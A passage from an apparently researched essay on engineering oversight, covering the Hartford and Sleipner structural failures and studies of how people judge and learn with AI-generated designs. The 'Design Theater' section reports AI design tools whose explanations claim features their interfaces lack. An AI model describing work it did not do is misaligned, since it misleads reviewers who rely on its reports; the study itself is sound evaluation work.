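Whichever explanation is right, the designers had several warnings. Inspectors reported excessive sagging while the frame was still on the ground. After the contractors raised it, they measured twice the sag that the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. When a subcontractor found that the frame had bent too far for the edge panels to fit, the project manager said to deal with it or be responsible for delays. A year later a member of the public raised concerns about the sagging, and the engineers said the roof was fine.

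An engineer with a sense of magnitude should notice when a measurement is twice as large as the prediction. The engineers didn't need any calculations to notice this, since other people kept pointing it out, but they trusted the analysis more than the measurements of the roof.

Thomas argues that a thorough hand check should have revealed the errors, because it forces an engineer to think about each assumption. That may be true of the missing braces, but an engineer who believed the braces were there would have used the shorter length in a hand calculation too, and found the bars strong enough. Martin and Delatte point out that engineers often overlook twisting because bars rarely fail that way. If Loomis and colleagues are right about the cause, a conventional hand check could have missed it.

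Nobody else was in a position to find the mistake. The construction manager refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work, calling it a waste of money. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* says the city required independent reviews of large private projects, but not of the Civic Center, because the city owned it.

### The Sleipner platform

The Sleipner A gas platform was to stand on a hollow concrete base in the North Sea. On 23 August 1991, its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord to fit the deck when a wall cracked. The base sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped, but the loss totaled about $700 million.

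The base consisted of 24 large round cells, with a small triangular space called a tricell wherever three cells met. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand high pressure. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that investigators from Statoil, the platform's owner, found that the computer analysis had given only 53 per cent of the correct shear forces in the area that failed, an underestimate of 47 per cent. Shear forces tend to slide one part of a wall past the next. Other accounts put the underestimate at between 43 and 47 per cent.

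Checking this force takes no more mathematics than the 8 m beam. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an engineering simulation association, treats the wall as a beam with water pressing evenly along it, so each end carries half the load. The NAFEMS figures imply a wall about 5 m long. Under 65 m of water, the pressure is roughly 650 kN per square metre, so a strip of wall one metre high carries about 3,250 kN and each end about 1,600 kN. An engineer who saw little more than half that force at the end of the wall on a printout would know something was wrong. NAFEMS says the designers do not appear to have done this check.

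The software's results were wrong because the designers had divided the area into too few pieces, some of them badly shaped. When NAFEMS analysed a similar wall using large pieces, one way of reading the results even put the shear in the wrong direction.

The designers also overestimated how much shear the wall could resist. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, trace this to formulas in the Norwegian concrete code. They compare the depths of water at which the wall should have failed and did fail:

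| Tricell wall | Depth of water |
|---|---|
| Failure predicted by the Toronto researchers' later analysis | 62 m |
| Actual failure | about 65 m |
| Depth the wall had to withstand safely | 70 m |
| Minimum failure depth, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Failure predicted by the code's formulas | 120 m |

These figures weaken the claim that a simple hand check would have saved the platform. If the 120 m prediction assumes the correct shear force, as it seems to, an engineer could have calculated the force correctly, applied the code and still approved the wall. Statoil's investigators concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a safe design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. But a hand check would have shown that the computer's forces were far too low, which might have led someone to examine the wall more closely.

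### Why nobody checked that wall

In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) argues that no error was visible while the designers were working, although a professor of marine engineering told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong. The designers followed accepted methods, and each decision seemed reasonable. For example, they filled in the sharp corners of the tricells to shorten the walls and save concrete. This reduced the number of pieces across each wall in the computer model from six to four, which they thought wouldn't matter.

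An outside firm, Veritec, raised concerns about long, narrow pieces in the model. The designers asked two consultants to review them and corrected some, but left those in the tricells. These were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees, within the 45 degrees the team's handbook allowed. But Veritec was worried about their proportions, which the skew angle does not measure.

Wackers relied partly on interviews with the company's engineers and on a report the design team had written to answer accusations against it. The engineers had an interest in describing the error as hard to see. Wackers is right that no rule banned the pieces they used, but they could have calculated the correct shear force at any time without such a rule.

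The more convincing explanation is that nobody had a reason to choose that wall for a manual check. The software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads. According to Collins and colleagues, it picked out the critical ones for engineers to check manually. Because the analysis understated the force on the tricell walls and overstated their strength, the software did not select the ends of those walls. The engineers could have done every manual check correctly and still missed the fault.

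People also had little chance to notice a problem when the results passed to the next firm. Wackers writes that the printed report showed only selected details in graphs. Much of the rest went as digital data straight into the program that worked out where to put the steel reinforcement.

### What hand-trained engineers missed

The senior engineers at Hartford had almost certainly learned to calculate by hand, although people often tell the Hartford and Sleipner stories as warnings about engineers who can't. They designed the roof around 1970, and Silman recalls that there were no packaged programs when he trained in the 1950s. The Sleipner team included experienced engineers as well as recent graduates.

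The Norwegian engineers had also kept the skill. After the sinking, the project team designed the replacement with methods from the slide-rule era because correcting the software would have taken too long. Collins and colleagues report that by the time the new computer results were ready, the engineers had designed the whole structure by hand and builders had finished most of it. The new base was joined to its deck in April 1993.

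This makes deskilling an unlikely explanation for Sleipner. The engineers who designed the replacement knew which wall had failed, and they may not have been the people who designed the original, but the industry could still do the calculation that would have exposed the error. Bernt Jakobsen, a senior engineer at Norwegian Contractors, told Wackers that when he saw the shape of the tricells at a meeting of the company's investigators after the accident, he recognised that their corners needed special reinforcement. He evidently had the knowledge, but he already knew from the accident that something was wrong.

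The two failures show that training in hand calculation is not enough to protect a structure. They can't show that it is useless, because nobody investigates structures that stayed up because an engineer caught an error. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) still recommended teaching more basic structural mechanics. It also recommended better coordination between preliminary design and computer analysis, so that engineers would have an early estimate to compare with the final results.

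### A second calculation

A reviewer who reads through someone else's calculations can easily accept the assumptions behind them. In an independent check, a second engineer starts from the drawings, decides how the structure carries its loads and calculates the forces without seeing the first engineer's work. The two engineers then compare answers and have to find the reason for any large difference, such as one getting 80 and the other getting 8.

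Some countries require a second engineer to check the design of important structures. In Germany, officially recognised proof engineers check the structural design of many buildings before construction. They receive the designer's calculations and can make their own for comparison. In the UK, the most complex highway structures need a Category 3 check, in which engineers from a separate organisation analyse the structure without relying on the designer's calculations.

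An independent engineer at Hartford would have had to decide what braced each bar, and might have noticed that some were unbraced. After the Sleipner accident, researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian institute, recalculated the forces with different software and got much higher values. They already knew where to look, but a full recalculation would have covered the failed wall anyway.

Veritec could probably have done such a recalculation before the accident, since it had carried out the main analysis for earlier platforms. But Statoil, which wanted to spend less of its own time on quality checks, gave Veritec a limited contract and chose which documents it would review. Veritec did raise a relevant concern, but its job was to comment on someone else's analysis.

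Even two separate calculations can share a mistake. Two engineers who applied the Norwegian code's formulas to the tricell wall would both have overestimated its strength. Independent checks work best when the engineers use different methods as well as different software.

A checker who recalculates a structure has to do much of what the designer did, without generating a new design. The drawings already fix the structure's shape and size, but the checker must still decide which parts carry the load and how they might fail. Someone who has only ever approved finished analyses could read another engineer's calculations but would struggle to produce a second set.

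If engineers let AI systems do this work, firms may find it harder to train people who can check independently. A second AI system could do the recalculation and might catch many errors. However, two systems with similar training could leave out the same brace, and their agreement would then give the engineer false confidence.

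## How well do designers judge designs that AI generated?

The engineers at Hartford and Sleipner checked structures that people had designed. A generative design tool can propose shapes that no engineer would have drawn, so a reviewer may have fewer similar cases to compare them with. Drones are convenient for testing how well people judge such designs, because a computer can simulate how long each hovers and how much it lifts.

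### Choosing a drone

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students at a US university to choose among AI-generated drones. Of these, 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists, and 127 were taking a second-year course in engineering design. Each student did three design problems online, choosing from 2 drones in one, 8 in another and 16 in the third. In one problem, a fire department wanted a drone to monitor wildfires. The drone had to hover for a long time, carry at least 10 kg of equipment, climb quickly and stay steady in a crosswind.

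The students made each choice three times. They saw the drones as computer-rendered pictures, as performance figures with charts, and as pictures and figures together. The figures included hover time, maximum lift, cost, weight and speed. Xu and colleagues then counted how often the students chose the drone that a formula had ranked first:

| Who chose, and from how many drones | Guessing | Pictures | Figures | Both |
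|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists, 2 drones | 50% | 14% | 93% | 59% |
| Engineering students, 2 drones | 50% | 10% | 98% | 66% |
| Hobbyists, 8 drones | 13% | 3% | 45% | 17% |
| Engineering students, 8 drones | 13% | 1% | 47% | 34% |
| Hobbyists, 16 drones | 6% | 0% | 34% | 17% |
| Engineering students, 16 drones | 6% | 1% | 43% | 27% |

When the students had only pictures, nearly nine in ten picked the wrong drone out of two. About half would have picked the right one by guessing, so something in the pictures must have misled them.

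People scored much higher when they saw the numbers, but adding the pictures lowered their scores in every row of the table. Xu and colleagues conclude that people choose best when they see only the numbers.

The hobbyists did no better than the engineering students. Despite their experience flying drones, they scored about as badly as the students when shown only pictures. When shown both pictures and figures, the hobbyists scored lower on all three problems, but there were only 29 hobbyists, so the gaps could be due to chance. Flying drones is also different from designing them, so we can learn little from this comparison about whether generating designs improves judgement.

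### How the formula picks a winner

The formula is called TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution). Engineers use it to rank options that are good in different ways. They imagine an ideal option with the best value on every measure and a worst option with the worst value on every measure. The top-ranked option is the real one that is closest to the ideal and furthest from the worst.

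Suppose a buyer is comparing three invented drones on hover time and price. The buyer first converts each measure to a scale from 0 for the worst drone to 1 for the best. Drone B hovers for 300 seconds, halfway between the others, so it gets 0.5 for hover time. It costs $600, close to the cheapest, so it gets 0.8 for price. The ideal drone would get 1 for both and the worst would get 0 for both. The distances follow from Pythagoras' theorem:

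Distance from B to the ideal = √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54

Distance from B to the worst = √(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.94

Score = 0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.54) = 0.64

| Invented drone | Hover time | Price | Score, equal weights | Score if hover time counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 s | $1,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 300 s | $600 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| C | 200 s | $500 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Drone B ranks first when the two measures count equally, but drone A ranks first for a buyer who cares mostly about hovering. Someone therefore has to decide how much each measure matters before TOPSIS can identify the best drone.

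Xu and colleagues gave equal weight to hover time, thrust, cost and effective lift (the load a drone can carry beyond its own weight). They also checked that no other drone was at least as good as the winner on every measure and better on at least one.

This scoring method largely explains why students judged designs so much better from figures than from pictures, because the figures included most of the numbers that go into the formula. In the two-drone problem, the winning drone hovers for 429 seconds against the other's 212, lifts 50 kg against 27, and costs $657 against $845. Anyone who can read a table would choose it from those numbers, which nobody could get from a picture.

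The equal weights are questionable for the larger problems, which required trade-offs. Xu and colleagues gave the three problems different requirements, such as low cost in one and low maintenance in another, but applied the same weights to all of them. Thrust and effective lift both depend on the drone's power, so power makes up half of the score.

In the sixteen-drone problem, the official winner's lead depends on which measures are counted and how they are scaled. The official winner lifts 241 kg, hovers for 238 seconds and costs $1,584. A conventional drone with six propellers lifts 154 kg, hovers for 194 seconds and costs $806. With all four measures on the 0-to-1 scale from the example, the official winner scores 0.77 and the conventional drone 0.66. Without thrust, which the students never saw, both score 0.73. With another common way of scaling the measures, the official winner leads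 even without thrust, by 0.77 to 0.69. A client who needs to carry only 10 kg, as the fire department did, might sensibly buy the cheaper drone.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that having more options overwhelmed people. Accuracy fell as the number of options increased, but so did the chance of guessing correctly. With figures alone, the engineering students were right 47 per cent of the time with eight drones and 43 per cent with sixteen, even though the chance of guessing correctly had halved. The three problems also used different drones, and only the two-drone problem had a winner that was better on every scored measure. A fair test would have added more drones to the same problem.

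### Why pictures changed people's minds

The drop in accuracy when students saw pictures as well as numbers is harder to dismiss, because the numbers were the same both times. Many students moved towards conventional drones, which Xu and colleagues define as symmetrical, with the propellers and body on one level. In the two-drone problem, 5 of the 156 students chose the conventional drone when they saw only the numbers, and 55 chose it when they also saw the pictures, although it was worse on every measure in the formula.

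Familiar shapes influenced students most when they saw only pictures. In the eight-drone problem, the favourite from pictures was a neat drone with four propellers, which 66 students chose. It was the most expensive of the eight, and only two students chose it from the numbers.

When students chose from pictures, they mainly cited symmetry, stability, reliability and cost, which they guessed from the drone's appearance. When they chose from numbers, they mostly cited hover time, lift and cost. Students who had both pictures and numbers still considered performance, and tended to choose the better performers among the conventional drones.

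Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. The pictures may have biased people against good but odd-looking drones, or they may have shown people real problems that the simulator missed. A lopsided drone, for example, might be hard to repair or unsteady in a crosswind. The instructions asked participants to consider such problems and warned that the designs might not work in real life, but someone who rejected a drone for a good practical reason would still have been marked wrong.

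Xu and colleagues also gave the survey to four engineers and designers from a large aerospace company. The professionals chose the official winner in 8 of 12 choices when they had numbers alone, but in only 1 of 12 when they also had pictures. One identified the winner of the eight-drone problem from its numbers, then pointed out flaws that could make it impractical and chose a drone that looked more reliable. In the sixteen-drone problem, all four chose the conventional drone with six propellers.

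Four people are too few to show how professionals in general would choose, but their answers show how a test can penalise expertise. If the professional was right about the flaws, the test counted good judgement as a mistake. The official winners had won only in a simulator, so the only way to check whether the professional was right would be to build the drones and fly them in the wind.

Everyone also seems to have seen the formats in the same order, with pictures first, then figures, then both, which may have affected their answers. Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the eight- and sixteen-drone problems for about half of the engineering students and found no significant difference, but that doesn't rule out an effect from the order of the formats. Practice can't easily explain why scores fell in the last format, since it should have raised them. But some students may have changed their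 answer because they were answering the same question for a third time. Giving each format to a separate group would avoid the problem.

Xu and colleagues did not vary how polished the pictures were, so they did not test the illusion of completeness that designers reported with CAD models. The evidence they cite on polish is mixed. Detchprohm and colleagues found that a picture's visual quality did not affect how well people thought a product would function, while Buskermolen and colleagues found that it changed the kind of feedback people gave.

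### Experts who rework what AI produces

Designers can usually change an AI-generated design, and their changes give some indication of what they think is wrong with it. Hou, Wang and colleagues watched designers do this in two experiments, reported in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (*Information Systems Research*).

Hou and colleagues first recruited 192 students at a university known for graphic design. The 84 design majors counted as experts, and the rest, who studied subjects such as marketing, counted as novices. Each student designed a poster to promote a rural county in south-east China, spending about 10 minutes on ideas and 27 minutes on the finished poster. The researchers randomly assigned students to use an AI image generator for the ideas, the finished poster, both or neither. Three professional designers then rated the work from 1 to 7 for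 novelty, relevance and complexity.

AI improved the ideas of experts and novices alike. In the second stage, it helped novices but did much less for experts. The table compares students who used AI only in that stage with similar students who never used it:

| Effect of using AI to finish the poster | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gain in novelty | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Extra gain in complexity | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
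| Time taken | No clear difference | 57% longer |

The experts' gains were not statistically significant. The difference between the experts' and novices' gains was significant for complexity and time but not for novelty, so AI may have made both groups' posters more novel to a similar degree.

Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 working designers and a newer image generator. The designers made an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income area. Those who used AI only in the second stage took about 15 minutes longer than those who never used it, but their work again did not improve significantly more.

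Screen recordings showed that working designers who used AI in the second stage spent the extra time making more changes to their work, an average of 16.3 compared with 13.0 for those without AI. Hou and colleagues attribute this to expertise fixation, the tendency of experts to stick to methods that have worked for them even when better ones exist. In experiments they cite, strong chess players won with a familiar five-move sequence and overlooked an unfamiliar one that took three moves. Similarly, an experienced designer may spend time making an AI-generated image fit their usual way of working.

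But designers with good judgement would also make more changes, because they would notice more faults. If an AI-generated barn has a crooked roof, a novice may leave it and finish early, while an expert spends ten minutes straightening it. Hou and colleagues treat the number of changes as a sign of fixation, so they can't tell whether a designer who makes many changes is fixated or careful. They themselves cite a study of medical coding (turning patients' records into standard codes) in which senior staff benefited less from AI, partly because they were more likely to spot its mistakes.

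The working designers also said that finishing a design with AI differed from their normal routine. This fits the idea that the tool disrupted their methods, but almost any new tool would differ from their routine, and the difference doesn't show that their changes were unnecessary.

The ratings can't settle this either. Straightening the roof makes the poster better but not more novel or complex, so an expert could correct several faults and barely raise the ratings. To find out, researchers could show a new panel each AI-generated image before and after the expert's changes and ask which version they would print.

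Researchers often use panels of designers as the standard, so the panels' judgement also needs checking. In *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), five professional designers rated 40 product concepts on novelty, feasibility, usability, range of functions and cost. They took about half an hour in total, or 45 seconds per concept. That may be enough to notice an original idea, but it is very little time to work out whether a factory could make the product.

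Hou and colleagues' experiments also involved some choosing between ideas. Working designers who had AI for the ideas stage tried 3.7 ideas on average, compared with 1.9 for those without it, and most designers in both groups took one idea forward. The panel rated only the submitted work, so nobody knows whether the designers discarded better ideas. They also chose among far fewer options than an architect with fifty layouts.

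### Explanations that don't match the design

AI tools often produce explanations along with their designs. The explanation for a web page may mention high-contrast colours and tabs that people can operate from a keyboard. A product manager with no design training might take this as evidence that accessibility has been dealt with.

In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) checked whether such statements are true. They gave five tools the same 24 tasks and collected 120 interfaces. Eight tasks were mainly about organising information, eight about visual style and eight about how the interface behaves, for example when someone books a table at a restaurant. The researchers listed every statement in the tools' explanations that was specific enough to check. Two evaluators then compared the statements with the interfaces, giving 1 point for a feature that was fully present,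 half a point for one partly present and nothing for one missing.

The average score was 0.75, which Imteyaz and colleagues describe as roughly a quarter of the stated reasoning not being implemented. Some of the promised features could have been partly delivered rather than missing, since a tool that fully delivered half of them and partly delivered the other half would also score 0.75. The average was lower for tasks about behaviour (0.66) than for those about organisation (0.79) or style (0.81).

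The evaluators also checked whether the results followed two design principles that each task implied but didn't name. For instance, a person filling in a long form needs a way to correct mistakes, even if the request doesn't mention one.

| Tool | Score for doing what it stated | Implied principles met (of 48) | Met in tasks about behaviour (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.87 | 26 | 1 |
| Bolt | 0.84 | 29 | 1 |
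| ChatGPT | 0.80 | 35 | 6 |
| Vercel v0 | 0.74 | 27 | 1 |
| Firebase Studio | 0.53 | 14 | 0 |

Claude's explanations were the most accurate, but its interfaces still missed nearly half of the implied principles. A reviewer who checked each statement in the explanation would find most of them true and could easily approve an interface with no way to undo a mistake. To notice the missing undo, the reviewer has to think about what the user needs, which the explanation may not mention. An architect reviewing a generated house design has the same difficulty with constraints that arise from its particular layout.

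The tools had to work without the ready-made components that some of them normally use, which may have lowered their scores on the implied principles. Companies also update these tools often, so the exact scores will soon be out of date.

Imteyaz and colleagues argue that faults in how an interface behaves are the hardest for non-experts to see. A clashing colour is visible in a screenshot, but a reviewer will notice a missing error message only after making an error. This is plausible, but they did not ask any designers or managers to review the interfaces. Their own evaluators usually agreed on what was missing, but worked from a list of things to look for, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have.

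A list is also less useful when nothing is obviously missing. In *Fixation by Design*, an essay drawing on her teaching at Harvard, Humbi Song points out that designers mostly choose between better and worse solutions rather than right and wrong ones. She thinks this makes an AI tool's failures harder to detect, and that designers catch them using what they already know about design. In her courses, students who started from AI-generated images described forgetting their own priorities. Without those priorities, a student has little to judge the next image against.

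### What students say they check

Students often say that they check AI's work. In *Tracing the Invisible*, Naik, Shukla and colleagues (2025) analysed written reflections from 33 teams in an undergraduate course on designing apps and websites. The teams had designed a fitness tracker, and their teachers had encouraged them to use AI and write about its advantages and challenges. About half the students were in their first year.

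Naik and colleagues found six kinds of judgement in the reflections. Students judged whether AI's answers were reliable, whether a task suited AI, and whether the results were good enough. They also described refining their prompts, weighing ethical concerns, and deciding how much responsibility to give the tool. One team wrote that it had to "double-check and revise the work". Another complained that the images had the wrong colours and style. A third used AI only to name the app and wouldn't have trusted it with anything more important.

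Some teams gave AI more authority. One used it as a "third-party" to settle disagreements within the group, so the students handed over some of the judging as well as the generating.

These reflections show that beginners know they should check AI's work, but not that they check it well. The teachers had asked students to describe challenges, so even a team that accepted all of the AI's output would have had a reason to mention errors. The students also wrote at the end of the project and could describe only the faults they had noticed, so a team that missed a serious accessibility problem would not have mentioned it.

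Imteyaz and colleagues identified what is wrong with their 120 interfaces, and Naik and colleagues recorded what students say they look for, but neither study measured how many faults people catch. Researchers could combine the two approaches by having students and experienced designers review the same interfaces, some with the tool's explanation and some without, and counting the faults each group catches. This could also show whether a confident explanation makes people catch fewer.

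### Knowing that AI made it

Knowing that AI generated a design may also bias people, so that they judge it differently than if they thought a person had made it. They might trust it too much, which is automation bias, or rate it lower because it came from AI.

Some of the students in Naik and colleagues' study objected to AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. The team that used it only to name the app was uneasy because AI "borrows from other work", and two other teams refused to use it at all. These may be good reasons not to use a tool, but they don't show whether a particular screen is easy to use. A reviewer with the same objections might look harder for faults and find more, or might reject sound designs.

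The drone study could not measure this effect, because Xu and colleagues told all participants that an AI system had generated the drones. The warning that the designs might not work may have made them especially suspicious of odd shapes. A student who would assume that an experienced engineer had a reason for making a drone lopsided might see the same drone as a computer's mistake.

Researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the design by telling half of the participants that an engineer designed the drones and the other half that AI did. If the AI label alone made people reject unusual drones, the second group would choose conventional ones more often. Real flight tests would then show whether that group's choices were better.

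### Testing people who still design

The professionals in Hou and colleagues' study all had design jobs, and the students in these studies were mostly taking courses in which they designed things themselves. None of the studies followed people after they had stopped generating designs, and each measured judgement only once, during a single session or project. None compared students who had learned to design with AI and those who had learned without it. The studies therefore can't detect deskilling or never-skilling.

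The drone study does show how much a score can depend on the conditions of a review. The same engineering students went from 10 per cent correct to 98 per cent within one survey, which is too little time to become expert drone designers. A test for deskilling would therefore need to use the same format each time. If an engineering firm tested its staff with tables of figures one year and pictures the next, their scores could fall sharply even though nobody had lost any skill.

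A better test would compare designers who are about to delegate generating designs to AI with similar designers who will keep generating their own. Both groups would judge a set of designs at the start and a new set of equal difficulty every year, always in the same format. Researchers would score the judgments against physical tests of the designs. If scores fell further among the designers who delegated, that would be good evidence of deskilling.

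## Do designers who ideate with AI learn less?

Yearly tests could show whether practising designers lose their judgement, but students haven't developed much yet. They risk never developing it (never-skilling), because an AI system may do the ideation they would have learned from.

Studies of design students have mostly measured outcomes such as how confident the students feel, how varied their ideas are and how good the results of one project look, rather than the students' judgement. The closest tests of what people can do once they no longer have the AI tool come from programming.

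### Confidence and effort

In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (2026), Krajcer, Schut and colleagues studied second-year user-experience design students. Each student worked on one of six briefs for a shared space, such as a meeting place for officials, developers and citizens. Over two weeks at home, they developed three concepts without generative AI, then three more with ChatGPT 3.5, the free version at the time.

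Of the 96 students on the course, 35 submitted everything the researchers needed. These students produced 214 concepts. Two professional designers rated the concepts for creativity without knowing which ones involved ChatGPT, and their ratings showed no significant difference. The students, however, felt less positive about the work they did with ChatGPT:

| Median agreement, from 1 to 5 | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
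|---|---|---|
| Confident in my design choices | 4 | 3 |
| Confident that I had creative ideas | 4 | 3 |
| The process stimulated creative thinking | 4 | 3 |
| The concepts were useful | 4 | 3 |
| My energy was high | 3 | 2 |
| I felt engaged | 3 | 3 |

Engagement also fell, though the median hides it. Krajcer and colleagues compared each student's two answers, and the falls outweighed the rises.

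Students also reported learning less about the problem when they used ChatGPT. This would matter because designers form many of their standards while exploring a problem, but the evidence is weak. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.029). However, Krajcer and colleagues ran four tests of how students thought about the task. Running more tests makes a chance finding more likely, so they multiplied the p-value by four. The corrected value, 0.116, is above the usual limit of 0.05.

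The order of the two rounds is a bigger problem. Everyone worked without AI first, so when they started using ChatGPT they had already used their first three ideas and may have been tired of the brief. Their next three ideas might have felt less exciting with any tool.

In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having some participants start with AI and others without it. The 36 participants were mostly design students and recent graduates. In each of two 25-minute sessions, they designed one or two social media adverts for a research group's website. They used ChatGPT's image generator in one session and their usual software, such as Photoshop or Canva, in the other. Neither their mood nor their confidence in their own ability differed significantly between the sessions. The order of the rounds in Krajcer and colleagues' study may therefore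 explain part of the drop they found, although 25 minutes may also be too short to change anyone's confidence.

Some practitioners worry that AI makes designers overconfident. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills*, Mehta describes designers who feel more capable as their skills decline, because polished AI output wins praise even when the designer contributed little. Mehta draws on experience in product companies and offers no measurements.

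For oversight, the accuracy of people's confidence matters most. Krajcer's students thought their ChatGPT concepts were less useful, while the experts found them just as creative. The students may have noticed weaknesses that the experts missed, or favoured ideas that felt more like their own. Krajcer and colleagues did not ask the students to judge other people's designs or look for faults, so the study did not test their design judgement.

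The interviews give more reason for concern. Thirty of the 35 students had asked ChatGPT for a detailed concept, mostly by entering their brief or a question based on it, and eight described copying its ideas with little change. Three of the five students interviewed struggled to explain important parts of concepts they had submitted, such as the purpose or the setting. A student who can't say what a meeting place is for will find it hard to judge whether the design would work.

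### Do AI images narrow students' ideas?

An early experiment suggested that AI images might cause design fixation, which would leave learners with fewer alternatives to judge a design against.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some visual design experience to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar in 20 minutes. Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. Twenty had no other help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney. Two raters counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch.

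People using Midjourney copied the most. Based on the researchers' estimates, a typical sketch had about 4.9 copied features with Midjourney, 4.6 with image search and 3.3 with neither. The Midjourney group's sketches were also less original than those of people with neither tool. The group tended to produce fewer and less varied sketches too, but the evidence for this was weaker.

Image search increased copying almost as much as Midjourney did, so most of the effect may come from looking at any pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also noticed that some participants fixated on the AI's images instead of the example. Their count of 14 features would not include this copying, so it may understate how much Midjourney influenced people.

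The adverts in Fu and colleagues' study seem to support the opposite conclusion. Five members of the research group that the adverts promoted and 155 online volunteers rated 105 adverts without knowing how participants had made them. Both groups found the AI-supported adverts more creative and more unusual, but not more useful.

These results are compatible, because the two teams defined originality differently. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues called an avatar sketch original if few other participants had a similar idea, while Fu and colleagues asked whether each advert looked creative. Adverts made with the same image generator could each look creative and still resemble one another, and Fu and colleagues did notice recurring bright colours and complicated layouts. Their raters also judged images that the AI had made, whereas the avatars were people's own drawings.

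Eleven of Krajcer's students complained that ChatGPT kept repeating similar ideas, and one told it to "please get out of the box already". But as a group, the students reported exploring about as many perspectives with ChatGPT as without it. Neither of the two later studies counted features copied from an example, so they don't directly confirm or contradict the original finding. Midjourney has also changed a great deal since Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used version 4 in May 2023.

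Unlike the other two teams, Fu and colleagues also tested participants' own creative thinking right after each session. Participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects, then rearranged the letters of words to make new words. Overall, they did about as well after designing with AI as after designing without it.

The 12 participants who had never used AI for design listed an average of 14.3 uses after the AI session, compared with 12.5 after designing without AI, and their uses fell into more categories. Unexpected images may have loosened their thinking, but the difference could also be due to chance. Fu and colleagues compared eight measures for the whole group and for four subgroups, up to 40 comparisons in all. If AI had no effect, about two of those would be expected to be statistically significant by chance. Even a real effect might be a temporary frame of mind, as in Berg's laboratory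 experiment.

The study also contains hints about judgement. Members of the research group criticised some of the AI-supported adverts for clutter and illegible text, and one found an image of an adult-looking figure with a hand on a child disturbing. The participants had submitted these adverts, so they had either missed the faults or run out of time to fix them. When asked to name their own best design, 17 of the 36 participants chose one made with AI. Fu and colleagues don't report whether the research group preferred the same designs. That comparison would have been a small test of the participants' judgement.

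### What people can do once the tool is gone

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 software developers, most of them junior, into two groups. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them. One group had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI on what they had learned.

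Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure the skills people need to oversee AI, so their quiz covered reading code, finding errors and understanding the ideas behind Trio, but not writing code. This makes it the nearest thing in these studies to a test of judgement.

Developers with AI scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

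Access to AI probably caused the lower scores, since the developers were randomly assigned. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think taught them to find faults. That fits the idea that designers learn to judge partly by remembering their own failures. But the developers took the quiz straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. Programmers can also run their code and see it fail within seconds, while an architecture student may never find out that a corridor was too narrow.

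*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Each user has a rating that rises and falls with contest results, as in chess. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick corrections after a failure.

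Among ordinary users, those whose practice showed more of these signs improved more slowly. A user one standard deviation above average on these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, when the average gain was about 300. Never-skilling might look like this over several years, but the effect is small and may have other causes. When Yao compared users at the same stage of their careers, those who joined shortly before AI coding tools appeared solved about as many problems at the first attempt as those who joined later. Codeforces also doesn't supervise its contests, so the ratings may partly reflect how well people use AI during them.

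Yao found no clear link between the signs and slower improvement among users who had reached the finals of two elite competitions, where contestants work under supervision without AI. At one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the opposite seemed to hold for finalists who had started competing since AI coding tools became available. Those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on slightly more successful teams, with about 0.12 more problems solved per standard deviation of shift, compared with an average of 4.8. This result just missed statistical significance and is based on 67 contestants.

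Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them, while others practise with its help. Both groups may show the same pattern on Codeforces, but only the second tends to get through qualifying rounds that ban AI. Yao's data can't prove this, and finalists also differ from other users in having coaches and teammates. But the explanation does fit the developers' quiz scores, which varied widely within the AI group.

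### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use:

| What developers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
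| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

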